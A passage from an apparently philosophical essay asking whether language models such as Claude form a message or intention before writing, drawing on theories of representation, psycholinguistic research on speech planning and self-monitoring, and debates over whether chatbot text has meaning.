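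Information here has a mathematical definition. If R is the state and z is what it might represent, the information that R carries about z is

I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z|R)

where H(z) measures how uncertain z is, and H(z|R) how uncertain it remains once R is known. Take a test in which half the questions have the answer "Madrid" and half "Lisbon". The uncertainty is one bit, as in a coin toss. If a certain pattern of activations occurs in 90 per cent of the Madrid cases and 10 per cent of the Lisbon cases, seeing whether it occurs reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, so the pattern carries about 0.53 bits of information about the answer.

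A word or activation can easily carry information about an answer without representing it. The word "Spain" carries the whole bit that separates questions whose answer is Madrid from those whose answer is Lisbon, because it appears in all of the former and none of the latter, but it does not represent Madrid. Researchers often look for information in activations by training a probe, a small model that reads it off. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it.

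The conditions about use are therefore harder to meet. Yetman compares a map of Toronto that someone uses to find the way with the same map used to mop up milk. The map carries information about the streets in both cases, but only the walker uses that information. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the walker does depends on it. Researchers can test whether a network uses a state by changing that state while the network runs, which they call steering. The effect has to fit what the state is supposed to represent. If changing a "Madrid" pattern into a "Lisbon" pattern makes the model write "Lisbon", the model was probably using the pattern to represent the answer. If the model writes gibberish, the change may only have disrupted its processing.

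Many philosophers add that a representation must be able to be wrong. For Nicholas Shea, whose theory Yetman draws on, correct representations explain why behaviour succeeds and incorrect ones explain why it fails. A squirrel that represents the position of a bird feeder can reach it by several routes, but will miss the feeder if someone has moved it. Yetman thinks Shea's theory ties representation too closely to success, since a person who always holds a map upside down reliably gets lost but still has a map. Jacqueline Harding, in a 2023 proposal for language models, makes misrepresentation a separate condition, alongside information and use. A simple case of misrepresentation would be a model that has a "Sydney" pattern after being asked for the capital of Australia and then answers "Sydney".

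But the kind of error that matters for a message is different from being wrong about Australia. Yetman's account covers states that are supposed to fit the world, but not states that the world is supposed to fit. An intention is the second kind, like the list that Anscombe's shopper carries. If Claude has a state that represents "Madrid" as the word to write, and an unlucky draw produces "Barcelona", the mistake is in the word. Evidence that the model treats such a mismatch as something to correct would therefore help show that the state is a plan and not just a prediction.

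*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) also requires that the error count as a failure within the system's own organisation, and not only in an observer's judgement. Wu classes weights and activations as statistical encodings, which compress regularities in the training data, and doubts that language models have clearly gone beyond this. An encoding becomes a representation in Wu's sense only if the system's operations are sensitive to what it is about, and not just to its statistical relations. Yetman argues that representations drive some of the behaviour of language models, but remains neutral on whether these concern the world or only text. Wu allows that activations may be representations in a weaker sense, which brings the two positions closer. Steering can support the claim that a model has representations in Yetman's sense, but to satisfy Wu it would also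 have to show that the model registers its own errors.

### Four places to look

The weights are the least likely place to find a stored message. They are the same whether a user asks about Spain or Peru, so they cannot contain what the model is about to say in a particular reply. They do contain facts, but a single weight contributes to a great many of them, and Steiner does not count representations with this total overlap as explicit.

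The activations at a single position, such as the question mark, do change with the question. They can satisfy all the conditions above, and they are a natural place for a message to form because the network has processed the whole question by that point. Later positions can use results from most layers at that position, but not the output of the last layer, which is used only to score the next token. A message that existed only in that output would be lost as soon as the program drew a token, except for any information in the token itself.

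A message that lasts through an answer has to be in the keys and values, the stored results of earlier positions that attention looks up. The program does not alter these once it has computed them, and a later position could retrieve a message from them in a single look-up, which also makes the message explicit by Kirsh's standard. Whether a state represents a message depends on what the state carries and does while it exists, so it doesn't matter that the program could recompute the store from the text instead of remembering it. Recomputing the store would produce the same pattern, and the network would use it in the same way. Being in the store is not enough for a pattern to represent a message, though, because later positions may never look it up, or may look it up for some other purpose.

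A sentence already written in a chain of thought, such as "The capital of Spain is Madrid", is explicit in every ordinary sense. But Cummins distinguishes what a system contains from what it represents to itself. A chess program's code may sit on the computer's disk, where the operating system reads it and the chess program does not. Similarly, a sentence in the chain of thought is the message behind an answer only if the model uses it in writing the answer. To find out, someone would have to change the sentence to "The capital of Spain is Seville" and see whether the answer changed too.

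### A topic, a word or a claim

Before it writes about Madrid, a model might represent only what the answer is for or about, such as that it should name a capital or keep to one sentence. Such a state would restrict what comes next without fully determining it, like Bratman's partial plans. As the chess program shows, behaviour that fits a goal is poor evidence that the system represents the goal. The DeepMind essay points out that bacteria pursue reproductive success effectively without representing it, so a model may still act as if it had a goal even when a search finds no representation of one.

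A model might instead represent a particular word several words in advance. In "The capital of Spain is Madrid", the last word could already be fixed when the model writes "The". That would be more specific than a topic, but it would not yet be a message, because "Madrid" can also appear in sentences with other meanings, such as "Madrid is not the capital of Portugal".

A representation of a whole proposition needs structure. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the language of thought notes that a person can judge that Mary kisses John without judging that John kisses Mary. A state that just combined Mary, John and kissing would not distinguish the two. Fodor concluded that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that whoever has a complex thought has all of its parts. Premise 2 requires a network to distinguish the two judgements, and to distinguish a claim from its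 denial. It does not require Fodor's conclusion, since a network might make these distinctions with a pattern that does not divide into a piece for each word.

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), researchers tested for propositions by training probes to read from a model's activations whether, after a given piece of text, a statement such as "the chest is empty" was true, false or undetermined. These statements were about a situation the text had already described, whereas a message concerns words still to come. A model can also represent a proposition without being about to assert it. When a user asks "Is Barcelona the capital of Spain?", the model may well represent that Barcelona is the capital, and then answer no. Philosophers sometimes describe this difference by saying that the same mental sentence can be in the "belief box", the "desire box" or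 the "intention box", depending on what the system does with it. To be a message, the proposition would have to be in the intention box.

| What the model might represent in advance | What would count as finding it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A goal or topic: the answer should name Spain's capital | A state present before the answer, across many wordings of the question, which researchers can change so that the model writes a fluent answer on another topic | An answer that suits the goal, or topic words in the question |
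| A particular later word: "Madrid" at the end of the sentence | A state that picks out "Madrid" several words early; changing it to "Lisbon" puts "Lisbon" in the same place | A probe that guesses the word from information the model does not use, or a high score for "Madrid" only when it is the next word |
| A whole proposition: Madrid is the capital of Spain | A state that differs for the claim, its denial and the same parts in another arrangement; changing it changes what the model asserts, in whatever words or language it answers | Separate states for "Madrid", "capital" and "Spain", or a proposition that the model represents only because the user mentioned it |

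## Whether people have a message before they speak

Psychologists have better evidence about how people speak than Kleist's recollections. Most have started from the familiar view that a speaker first has a message and then finds words for it.

### From message to sound

The Dutch psychologist Willem Levelt gave this picture its standard scientific form in his 1989 book *Speaking*. He divided speaking among several components, each passing its result to the next. Suppose the tourist has just called Barcelona the capital, and the guide is about to say "Madrid is the capital of Spain."

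The first component, which Levelt called the conceptualiser, produces the message. The guide wants to correct the tourist and knows several facts that would help. She could mention the parliament or the royal palace, but she can't say everything at once, so she selects a portion for her next utterance. That portion is the preverbal message, which contains no words or word order. It usually amounts to a proposition or two, though it can be a single concept when someone just names an object. Hers identifies Madrid as the city and Spain as the country, and it takes account of what the tourist already knows.

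Next she chooses words and arranges them. The same message could become "Madrid is the capital of Spain" or "Spain's capital is Madrid". The choice depends partly on what she has recently heard, since people tend to reuse a sentence's structure even when they use none of its words. At this stage a word is only what psychologists call a lemma, an entry with a meaning and a grammar but no sounds. Thinking of Madrid also activates the entries for similar things, such as Lisbon and Barcelona, and she normally chooses the most active one.

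She then retrieves the sounds of each word, fits them into syllables, beginning with the first, and turns the result into movements of her tongue, lips and larynx. Meanwhile she monitors her speech by listening to herself, and Levelt proposed that she also has an inner loop. People can plan sounds faster than they can pronounce them, so the plan waits briefly in a store, where she can check it before she says it. She makes both checks with the system she uses to understand other people, and she compares the words with the message to see whether they are right.

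Levelt's conceptualiser delivers just what premise 2 requires. Most of the evidence for his model, however, concerns the later stages.

### Slips of the tongue

Much of that evidence comes from slips. Just after hearing the tourist's remark, the guide might say "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", choosing a wrong word with a related meaning but pronouncing it correctly. Or she might say "Madrid is the capital of stain", choosing the right word but muddling its sounds. Real slips divide fairly cleanly into these two types, which suggests that people select a word by its meaning and retrieve its sounds in a separate step. People with a word on the tip of their tongue have selected it but can't retrieve all its sounds. An Italian who can't think of the word for "pen" will usually still know that it is feminine.

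Other slips show how far ahead people prepare. The guide who said "Spain is the capital of Madrid" must have had "Spain" ready when she began, though it belonged at the end of the sentence. In "John dropped his cuff of coffee", an example from the linguist Victoria Fromkin, the f of "coffee" appears two words early. Sometimes the stems of words swap places while their endings stay put, as in "in the read for mooding", so the speaker must already have had some frame for the phrase.

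Slips occur only about once in every thousand words, so they are limited evidence, and the stages of speech production may be less separate than slips suggest. Muscle measurements during slips often show movement towards the intended sound and the mistaken one at the same time. Brain recordings also show effects of a word's sounds very early in its production, perhaps before the speaker has finished selecting the word.

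A corrected slip can also seem to reveal a message, but it may show only what the speaker believes. If the guide says "Barcelona, sorry, Madrid is the capital", she may have meant Madrid all along, or she may have caught the mistake simply because she knows that Barcelona isn't the capital, as a bystander could. Philosophers draw on such cases when they discuss what makes an utterance the word it is. It would be more telling if she said something true and corrected it anyway, as in "Madrid is the biggest city in Spain, I mean, the capital." She must then be comparing her words with what she was trying to do, although her aim might be no more definite than to put the tourist right about capitals.

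Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) complain in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* that theorists in this tradition have mostly ignored how the message comes about. They quote Levelt's remark that "where intentions come from is not a concern of this book". Setting that question aside was a sensible way to divide up the work, but it means that the message entered the model as an assumption. Slips of the tongue are evidence for the processes that Levelt placed below the message.

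### Starting before the end is ready

Levelt did not think that people prepare whole sentences before they start speaking, and hardly any psychologist thinks so. Speakers pause or say "um" about once every twenty words, often because the next part isn't ready. Even fluent speakers prepare later words while they pronounce earlier ones. In some experiments, making the last word of a simple sentence harder to find did not delay the start of the sentence.

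Eye movements suggest that speakers find their words one by one, just before they need them. When people describe a picture of a dog chasing a cyclist, they can take in the scene within a few tenths of a second. Yet they typically look at the dog for about a second before they say "dog", and they look to the cyclist while still saying the first part of the sentence. They spend about as long looking at each figure as they would need to name it on its own.

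Psychologists agree only that a fluent speaker must have selected the first content word and retrieved its first sound before she starts a sentence. They still dispute whether she must also have grasped the whole event she is describing, or chosen the sentence's structure or its verb.

Premise 2 is about the message, though, and a speaker could have the whole message while lacking most of the words. The picture experiments can't rule this out. People who describe a picture have seen the whole scene before they speak, and researchers use pictures because they determine what the speaker will talk about. Similarly, the tourist's mistake gave the guide the content of her remark about Madrid. These experiments reveal much less about someone who has to think of something to say.

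The Swedish linguist Per Linell argued in 1982 that ordinary conversation is mostly of that second kind. He thought people usually start talking without knowing exactly what they will say, and that their intentions are vague at first and become definite as they put them into words. On his view, Kleist's experience of finding the end of a thought by starting the sentence is normal, and the guide's quick correction is a special case.

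### Dennett's tournament of words

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett started from Levelt's model but objected to the conceptualiser. If the preverbal message already specifies what the speaker will assert, then "most of the hard work of composition has happened" before the model begins. The model would explain how people pronounce their thoughts but not how they compose them. Ryle raised the same worry in his regress argument, about an act of composing that comes before speech.

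Dennett's replacement drew on Pandemonium, an early artificial intelligence program by Oliver Selfridge. In Edge's *Intuition Pumps*, Dennett describes it as a crowd of semi-independent "demons" that all clamour for attention when a problem comes up. In speech, the demons are specialised brain circuits that propose words and phrases in parallel. When the tourist calls Barcelona the capital, the guide's candidates might include "Madrid", "no", "actually", a joke about football and the word "Barcelona". Her "mind-set", as Dennett called it, favours some of these without specifying a sentence. The candidates combine and compete within milliseconds, and no single subsystem could perform the speech act or order the others to do so.

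The available words therefore help determine what the speaker says, as well as how she says it. If the joke happens to come together first and suits her mood, she makes it. Her utterance has no complete content until she produces it, and she often learns exactly what she is saying as she says it. In a summary of the book, Dennett (1993) denied that the brain has any headquarters where everything comes together for a "Central Meaner". The psychologist Bernard Baars had made a related proposal in 1980, in which the brain issues several rough, competing plans and semi-independent subsystems work out the details.

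Some of Dennett's evidence was anecdotal. According to Real Sciences' *Dilemma of speech production*, a blog summary of the chapter, he quoted Bertrand Russell's remark that he had not known he loved a woman until he heard himself telling her so. Dennett also cited research on Freudian slips, in which the wrong word serves another of the speaker's goals. These slips suggest that several goals are active at once. A follower of Levelt could accept this but reply that the goals compete inside the conceptualiser.

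That reply applies to the whole theory. The competition could end before the person says the first word, and the winning candidate would then be a complete message of the kind premise 2 requires. To refute the premise, Dennett also needs the claim that competition continues during speech, and in 1991 there was very little direct evidence for it.

If Dennett is right, however, the argument from the missing message is much weaker. A language model's program has no separate stage for composing a message, but on his account a person doesn't have one either. Instead, a person has a mind-set that makes some candidates more likely to win, and a model's activations might contain something that plays a similar part.

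### Saying "grey" and hearing "green"

More than twenty years later, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) tried to test the two views in *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* by having people say one word and hear themselves say another. A speaker who compares what she hears with a message fixed in advance should notice the exchange at once and blame something outside herself. If she relies partly on listening to find out what she has said, she might accept the substitute.

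The team recruited 83 native Swedish speakers at Lund University, most of them students, and lost five people's data to technical faults. The remaining 78 did a Stroop test, in which people see colour words and name the colour of the letters. If the word "green" appears in grey letters, the right answer is "grey". Each person saw 250 words, for a fifth of a second each. They heard their own voice through heavily insulated headphones, a little louder than usual to mask any sound that leaked in.

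An experimenter in a hidden control room recorded each speaker saying "grey" and "green", which sound fairly similar in Swedish (*grå* and *grön*). On four later occasions, as the speaker correctly said one of these words, a program blocked the sound and played the recording of the other. The substitute was always the word spelled out on the screen, which is the mistake people are prone to make on this test. The question "What did you say?" then appeared. It also appeared after four ordinary answers, which people repeated accurately 99.4 per cent of the time. The experimenter interviewed the speakers afterwards, asking increasingly pointed questions and finally revealing the trick.

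Four exchanges for each of 78 people made 312 in total. The team dropped 16 because they had no suitable recording and 12 more because the speaker had made a real mistake in the test. Of the remaining 284, they excluded the 129 that came after a speaker had first noticed an exchange, because that speaker then knew to listen for them. This left 155.

Speakers were less likely to detect an exchange when it was well timed. The team had decided beforehand that a mismatch of 5 to 20 milliseconds was ideal, and 92 of the 155 exchanges met that standard. Speakers detected 32 per cent of these, compared with more than half of those with worse timing. The 32 per cent includes even vague suspicions and cases where speakers said they had noticed something odd only after they learned of the trick.

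Ninety-one exchanges went undetected. In 35, the speaker answered the question with the word from the headphones. In 15, the speaker offered a correction, such as "I mean grey". In another 27, the speaker gave the right word but said in the interview that they were correcting an earlier mistake, though they had not made one. The other 14 were unclear. The first three groups total 77, which is the 85 per cent of undetected exchanges that Lind and colleagues report as accepted, and about half of the 155 exchanges they analysed.

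Lind and colleagues concluded that people listen to themselves partly to find out what they mean, and that a speaker's intentions can be "underspecified" even for the speaker. Both claims go further than the data, especially the second, because everyone in the study knew what they were supposed to say from the colour on the screen. In their theoretical paper, Lind and colleagues grant that asking people what they had intended would have been pointless, since the instructions had settled it and both theories would predict the same answer.

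A woman who says "I mean grey" still knows what she meant to say, but she is wrong about which word she said. Her mistake is reasonable, because people who hear the wrong word in their own voice have nearly always made a slip. Someone with a complete message in advance would draw the same conclusion. So the experiment is evidence against the idea that people know what they have said by comparing the sound with a stored intention and disowning whatever doesn't match, but it provides little evidence about whether they had the intention.

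The result is harder to reconcile with Anscombe's view that people know their own intentional actions without observation. On the accepted trials, speakers let what they observed override what they had intended to say.

### How many speakers noticed

In 2015, speech researchers at University College London published a critique, and the Lund team replied. The critics first disputed the count. They said speakers had detected about 73 per cent of the exchanges, so most people must have had some idea of what they had really said. They did not show their calculation, but counting all 284 usable exchanges and treating only the 77 clearly accepted ones as unnoticed gives the same figure.

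| | Lind and colleagues | A count that yields the critics' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges in the total | 155 | 284 |
| The 129 exchanges after a speaker's first detection | Left out | Counted as detected |
| The 14 unclear cases | Counted as undetected | Counted as detected |
| Share detected | 41% overall, 32% with the best timing | 73% |

The Lund team replied that both theories predict detection once a speaker knows about the trick, so the later exchanges can't help choose between them. This seems right, but leaving out the later exchanges makes detection look rarer than it was, because a speaker who noticed the first exchange contributed one to the total, while a speaker who never noticed any could contribute four. The fairest figure, which the team gave in their reply, counts only each speaker's first exchange, whatever its timing. Speakers detected 38 per cent of these. Most people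 therefore missed the first exchange, but a large minority caught it without any warning, and they must have known which word they had said by some route other than the headphones.

The critics' second point was that a recording does not sound to a speaker like her own voice, which she normally hears partly through the bones of her skull. She could also still feel her mouth forming the other word. The Lund team had not tried the experiment with a stranger's voice, so they could not tell whether speakers had mistaken the recording for their own speech or would have been confused by any voice. The team answered that they would gladly extend their conclusion to other people's voices, provided the words were plausible in context. This answer keeps the general claim that people infer what they have said, but gives up any special role for hearing oneself.

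The two sides also disagreed about the task. To name the colour, people have to hold back the printed word, which they have automatically prepared to say. The critics argued that this effort leaves less attention for checking their speech. Lind and colleagues replied that checking was unusually easy, because the right answer had just been on the screen and people made mistakes only about 2 per cent of the time. Both points are fair, but the critics' difficulty remains, because the word people heard through the headphones was the one wrong word they were already half prepared to say. Lind and colleagues themselves expected that someone who named a picture of a cat and heard "mat" would not be fooled. It is still unknown how often people would accept a substitute in the middle of a conversation.

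### Later experiments

Direct replications of the word exchange are hard to find. Later experiments have mostly changed the voice or its pitch, and their results are mixed.

*Rubber voice illusion exposed neural correlates of voice perception and vocal adaptation* (Welp, Hildelbrandt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing control. In the study, 60 people repeated short syllables while hearing either their own voice or a stranger's through headphones, then rated statements such as "I spoke what I heard". When they heard their own voice, 53 of the 60 agreed. When a stranger's voice made the same sound at the same time, 30 agreed, though the average rating was close to neutral. When they said "bi" and the stranger said "ah", only 8 agreed.

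Half of these people accepted a stranger's voice as their own, but few accepted a different syllable. The two syllables sound nothing alike, neither was a plausible mistake for the other, and people heard the mismatch repeatedly rather than four times in ten minutes. The Lund team's theory would also predict rejection under those conditions, so this result isn't strong evidence against their extension to any voice.

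Welp and colleagues also measured an early brain response to sound that is normally weaker when people speak than when they listen. Many researchers take this weakening as a sign that the brain predicts the sound of its own speech. The response was about half as strong during speech, and the weakening was nearly as large when the stranger said the wrong syllable. If the brain was predicting the sound, the size of the response did not depend much on whether the prediction was correct. Predicting a sound is also very different from representing a message.

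In *Embodiment in a virtual body that speaks produces agency over the speaking*, Banakou and Slater (2017) report that people who stayed silent while looking out from a virtual body that talked could come to feel that they had done the talking. However, Discover's *Study Stresses the Importance of Recognizing Our Own Voice* describes research in which that feeling depended heavily on whether people recognised the voice as theirs, which favours the London critics. Similarly, Lind and colleagues cite a study in which typists took credit for corrections, and blame for errors, that experimenters had secretly inserted. Researchers have since inserted words into language models' answers to see whether the models disown them.

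Lind went on to test an argument for Levelt's inner loop. People sometimes break off a mistaken word less than 350 milliseconds after it goes wrong, which seemed too fast for someone who had to hear the mistake first. In the doctoral thesis *Semantic Self-monitoring in Speech* (Lind 2014), people read aloud while wearing headphones that sometimes substituted another word for the one they said. They knew this would happen and had to stop as quickly as possible when it did. More than half of the interruptions came within 350 milliseconds, and a few within 100. Hearing is evidently fast enough, so quick corrections don't prove that there is an inner loop. But these readers could recognise a substitute only because they knew which word they were saying. The experiment removes one reason to believe in an inner check on the plan, but it isn't evidence against the plan itself.

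### What a speaker needs in order to start

Some speech clearly satisfies premise 2. A person about to say "grey" in a Stroop test has settled on a one-word message before speaking, and the guide may have had her whole correction ready. The evidence is weaker for most talk. The eye-movement studies show speakers finding words as they go, but somebody else supplied the content. No experiment described here established how much of an unprompted remark a person already had in mind partway through saying it.

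This makes it harder to use psychology to support premise 2. Levelt's model includes a complete message, but largely by assumption, and that message covers only the next portion of speech and may be a single concept. Linell and Dennett deny that the message is usually complete. If they are right about even some ordinary remarks, premise 2 implies that people don't make those remarks on purpose. It would be more sensible to give up the premise than to accept this conclusion about remarks in a lively conversation.

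Defenders of a message are probably right that a speaker has at least an aim and some material ready in advance. A person who corrects a true sentence because it wasn't the one she wanted has an aim that her words can miss, and slips like "cuff of coffee" show that she has material ready a few words ahead. Her aim may be like one of Bratman's partial plans, which leave details to be filled in later. A language model with a comparable aim and its next few words in its activations would not have a complete message, but psychologists have not shown that a fluent speaker needs one.

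## Whether meaning requires an intention, and whether a model has one

If ordinary speakers often start speaking without a complete message, a language model's lack of one would not show that its sentences mean nothing. Several philosophers and linguists have a different reason for thinking that they mean nothing. They hold that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if someone means something by them, and that nobody means anything by a chatbot's words.

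The dispute goes back to a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, quotes their conclusion that a training task which "only uses form as training data" cannot, even in principle, teach a model meaning. By form they meant words as marks or sounds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report a related argument from the same paper, that a model cannot intend to refer to bats or briefcases because it has had no contact of its own with them.

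A year later, Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them, as a parrot says "Polly wants a cracker". In a passage that Stone and Stojnić quote, Bender and her co-authors explain that the text still seems meaningful because people can't help reading fluent language as somebody's attempt to tell them something. If nobody was trying to tell them anything, the passage argues, the meaning they find is an illusion.

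The claim about form now looks too strong. Grindrod points to a discovery from 2013 about word vectors that came from training a small network to predict missing words in unlabelled text:

v(queen) − v(king) ≈ v(woman) − v(man)

In a set of word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" has roughly the same length and direction as the step from "man" to "woman". The vectors encode something like the difference between male and female, though no label in the text marked it. Statistical analysis can uncover hidden variables behind data, and some of the hidden variables behind a text are facts about meaning. However, a network could encode the fact that queens are female and still have nothing that connects the word "queen" with any actual queen. Philosophers call this the vector grounding problem, and it is the hardest part of Bender and Koller's case to answer.

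### Which bat is in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the strictest form of the sceptical conclusion, that a chatbot's sentences lack even their ordinary literal meaning. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two unrelated words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment, and what Sita has said seems to depend on which she has in mind. In the most telling version, she sees a cricket bat in the window and mistakes it for the animal. Everyone else can see what it is and naturally assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If that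 is right, her own thought fixed the meaning, even though everyone around her had good reason to interpret her differently.

Pronouns and adjectives such as "tall" raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers will take "she" to be Maya. Readers who know that Sita is short-sighted and can only recognise people from afar with her red glasses on may take "she" to be Sita. "Malik is quite tall," said of a five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall, is true if he is being compared with other boys his age and false if he is being compared with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can decide between such readings, so if a chatbot has no intentions, there is no fact about which reading its sentence has.

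Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that intention matters even for plain sentences such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", because no string of sounds or letters means anything by itself, and the same string could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give it a meaning, but something must determine which conventions a speaker is using. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it may be about the storage space at the back of a car. Sita's intention determines which variety she is speaking. She can't mean whatever she likes, though. Among Canadians in Toronto, she has no reason to expect anyone to think of a car, so she cannot properly intend that meaning.

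Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that chatbots are useful. They think people read chatbot text as a passer-by would read an ant's trail in the sand that happened to look like a sentence, even though the ant had said nothing. People pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text and choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something, and they often do learn from it.

### An intention with no message

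An obvious objection is that nobody goes through all this when they talk. A child can use the word "bat" without having the concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree, and their answer distinguishes their view from the missing-message argument.

They require only implicit intentions. They define an explicit intention to say something as a thought made up of concepts, which the speaker could put into words. An implicit intention is just a connection between what a speaker represents and what she does. Sita, for example, has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, the animal and the sports equipment. If a belief containing the animal concept leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window," then she intended to say something about an animal. Her intention consists in this belief explaining her utterance.

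Sita therefore need not have composed anything or decided to speak. The tour guide who said "Madrid's the capital" without thinking first would qualify, because a belief she had held for years explains why she said it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye thus accept something close to premise 1 of the argument from the missing message, that an output is intentional only if an intention with that content produced it, but they do not need premise 2, which requires an explicit message in advance.

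Evidence about planning therefore bears less directly on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion than one might expect. If researchers proved that a model never prepares more than one word ahead, a thought might still explain each of its sentences. If they proved that a model prepares whole sentences, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would ask whether the prepared state was about Madrid or only about tokens. But their definition makes their second premise partly a question of fact. If a state inside Claude has the content that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that state explains why Claude writes that it is, then Claude has an implicit intention. To rule this out, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to show that no state of a language model could have such content.

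### The case against the model's states

Some of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons concern tokens. Byte pair encoding, a common method of making tokens, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges neighbours that often occur together. For English text, the resulting vocabulary will probably include "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". Frequent strings are often not units of meaning, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that tokenization removes the information about which units are meaningful before the model starts processing.

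But the network may be able to recover that information, and people have to do something similar with speech, which has no reliable gaps between words. Stone and Stojnić give the example of a run of sounds that could be "I wanna racket" or "I wanna rack it", so a listener has to infer where the words divide. They cite experiments suggesting that people learning a language and machine-learning models use similar statistical evidence to find word boundaries. Awkward tokens give the network extra work, but they don't show that it fails to recover the information.

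Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that "bat" has the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment, so that nothing in the model could distinguish the two. This is true of the vector that the program looks up for each token at the start. Grindrod calls such vectors static, and in older systems they were all there was, so that "bank" had one vector for rivers and finance alike. In a current language model, the static vector is only the input to the first layer. Attention then computes a new vector for each word as a weighted sum over the words it can draw on:

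new(i) = Σ a(i, j) · V x(j)

Here x(j) is the current vector of word j, V is a transformation the network has learned, and a(i, j) is the weight word j gets in the computation for word i. The weights add up to 1. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for animals and one for sport, and V changes nothing. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "cave" as (3, 0) and "baseball" as (0, 3). If "bat" and its neighbour each get half the weight, "bat" becomes (2, 0.5) after "cave" and (0.5, 2) after "baseball". Real models do this with thousands of numbers per vector, over many layers.

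Training encourages a model to separate a word's senses. Stone and Stojnić explain that a model predicts the surrounding text better if its vector for "racket" moves one way near "tennis" and "serve" and another way near "din" and "banging". They cite studies which found that language models do encode such fine differences of sense.

The point applies to one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own examples, in which a user asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and has the ability to fly. They say there is no fact about which kind of bat the answer refers to. Yet the network had processed the words "mammals" and "fly" before it produced "bat", and the activations that led to that word would differ from those behind an answer about baseball equipment. They settled which kind of bat Sita meant by asking which of her internal representations led to the word.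 The same test would distinguish the chatbot's two uses of "bat".

This does not answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper objection. Even if a model has two patterns for the two kinds of bat, something has to make one of them represent animals. Engineers use the same kind of network on images, brain scans and proteins, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that it cannot detect which of these its numbers stand for. They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If that community's texts had the same statistics as ours, training on them would produce the same weights and outputs, so the weights alone can't make "bat" mean a bat.

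That seems right, but it is just as true of a pattern of firing neurons considered in isolation. Sita's pattern is presumably about bats because of its connections with bats, or with other people's talk about bats. The thought experiment shows that what is inside a system does not determine what its states are about. The system's history might still do so, and a model trained on English has a different history from one trained on English*, however similar their weights.

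Finally, they argue that since developers train a model to predict tokens from start to finish, any implicit intentions it has must be intentions to predict tokens. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, dispute the premise by asking how a thing gets its function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. Many people use the spray WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and have apparently not reworked it, so lubrication is not its function. Language models resemble Play-Doh, because developers go on to train them to answer questions and follow instructions. Describing a model as a token predictor also doesn't explain why a model trained on baseball can name the pitchers of the 1970s but can't describe how to whisk an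 egg, while a model trained on baking can do the reverse.

Grzankowski and colleagues explicitly set aside whether models mean anything. Having a function is also not enough for having an intention, since a thermostat has a function but intends nothing. Grindrod also doubts that later training could give a model's words meaning, because GPT-3 wrote impressive text before it had any such training, and it would be odd if such a marginal procedure had so large an effect. The judgement that later training is marginal fits the models of 2020 better than current ones, which developers also reward for correct solutions to hard problems.

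A simpler reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye is that a process can select for one thing while its products aim at another. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning and natural selection share a mathematical structure, in which whatever succeeds becomes more common. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but Sita is not trying to leave descendants when she mentions the bat. Similarly, a model's training objective doesn't settle what its internal states represent.

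Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast a model with Sita, a person giving directions from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the names, remembers that the F train goes there, and answers because she believes it. They say a model has no memories about Jackson Heights to consult, only information about which tokens go with which, and that it picks among tokens partly at random. But their argument, like LeCun's argument that models do not plan, relies mostly on how tokens are generated, which doesn't show what the network has stored.

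### Reference through other people's words

Other philosophers reject the first premise. Many start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In a 2024 paper, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen used the example of Luke, who reads that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete and repeats it. Luke had never heard of Peano before, and the one thing he now believes about him is false, since Gödel proved it. But Luke's claim is still about Peano, the Italian mathematician, because his use of the name goes back through other people's uses to Peano himself. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model is in a similar position. Its training text consists of words with such histories, not just bare shapes, and those histories may be enough for the model's words to refer.

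In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) objects that a word's history doesn't determine its reference even for people. The history of "water" leads back to H2O, but also to oxygen, which was present wherever H2O was. Something else must explain why "water" doesn't mean oxygen. Ordinary speakers' deference to experts may not explain this either, because chemists themselves use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment.

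This is a problem for a theory of how words acquire their reference, but it is less of a problem for the claim about models. Whatever made "water" refer to water and not oxygen did so long before anyone trained a language model. Mandelkern and Linzen's claim requires only that the model take over a reference the community has already fixed.

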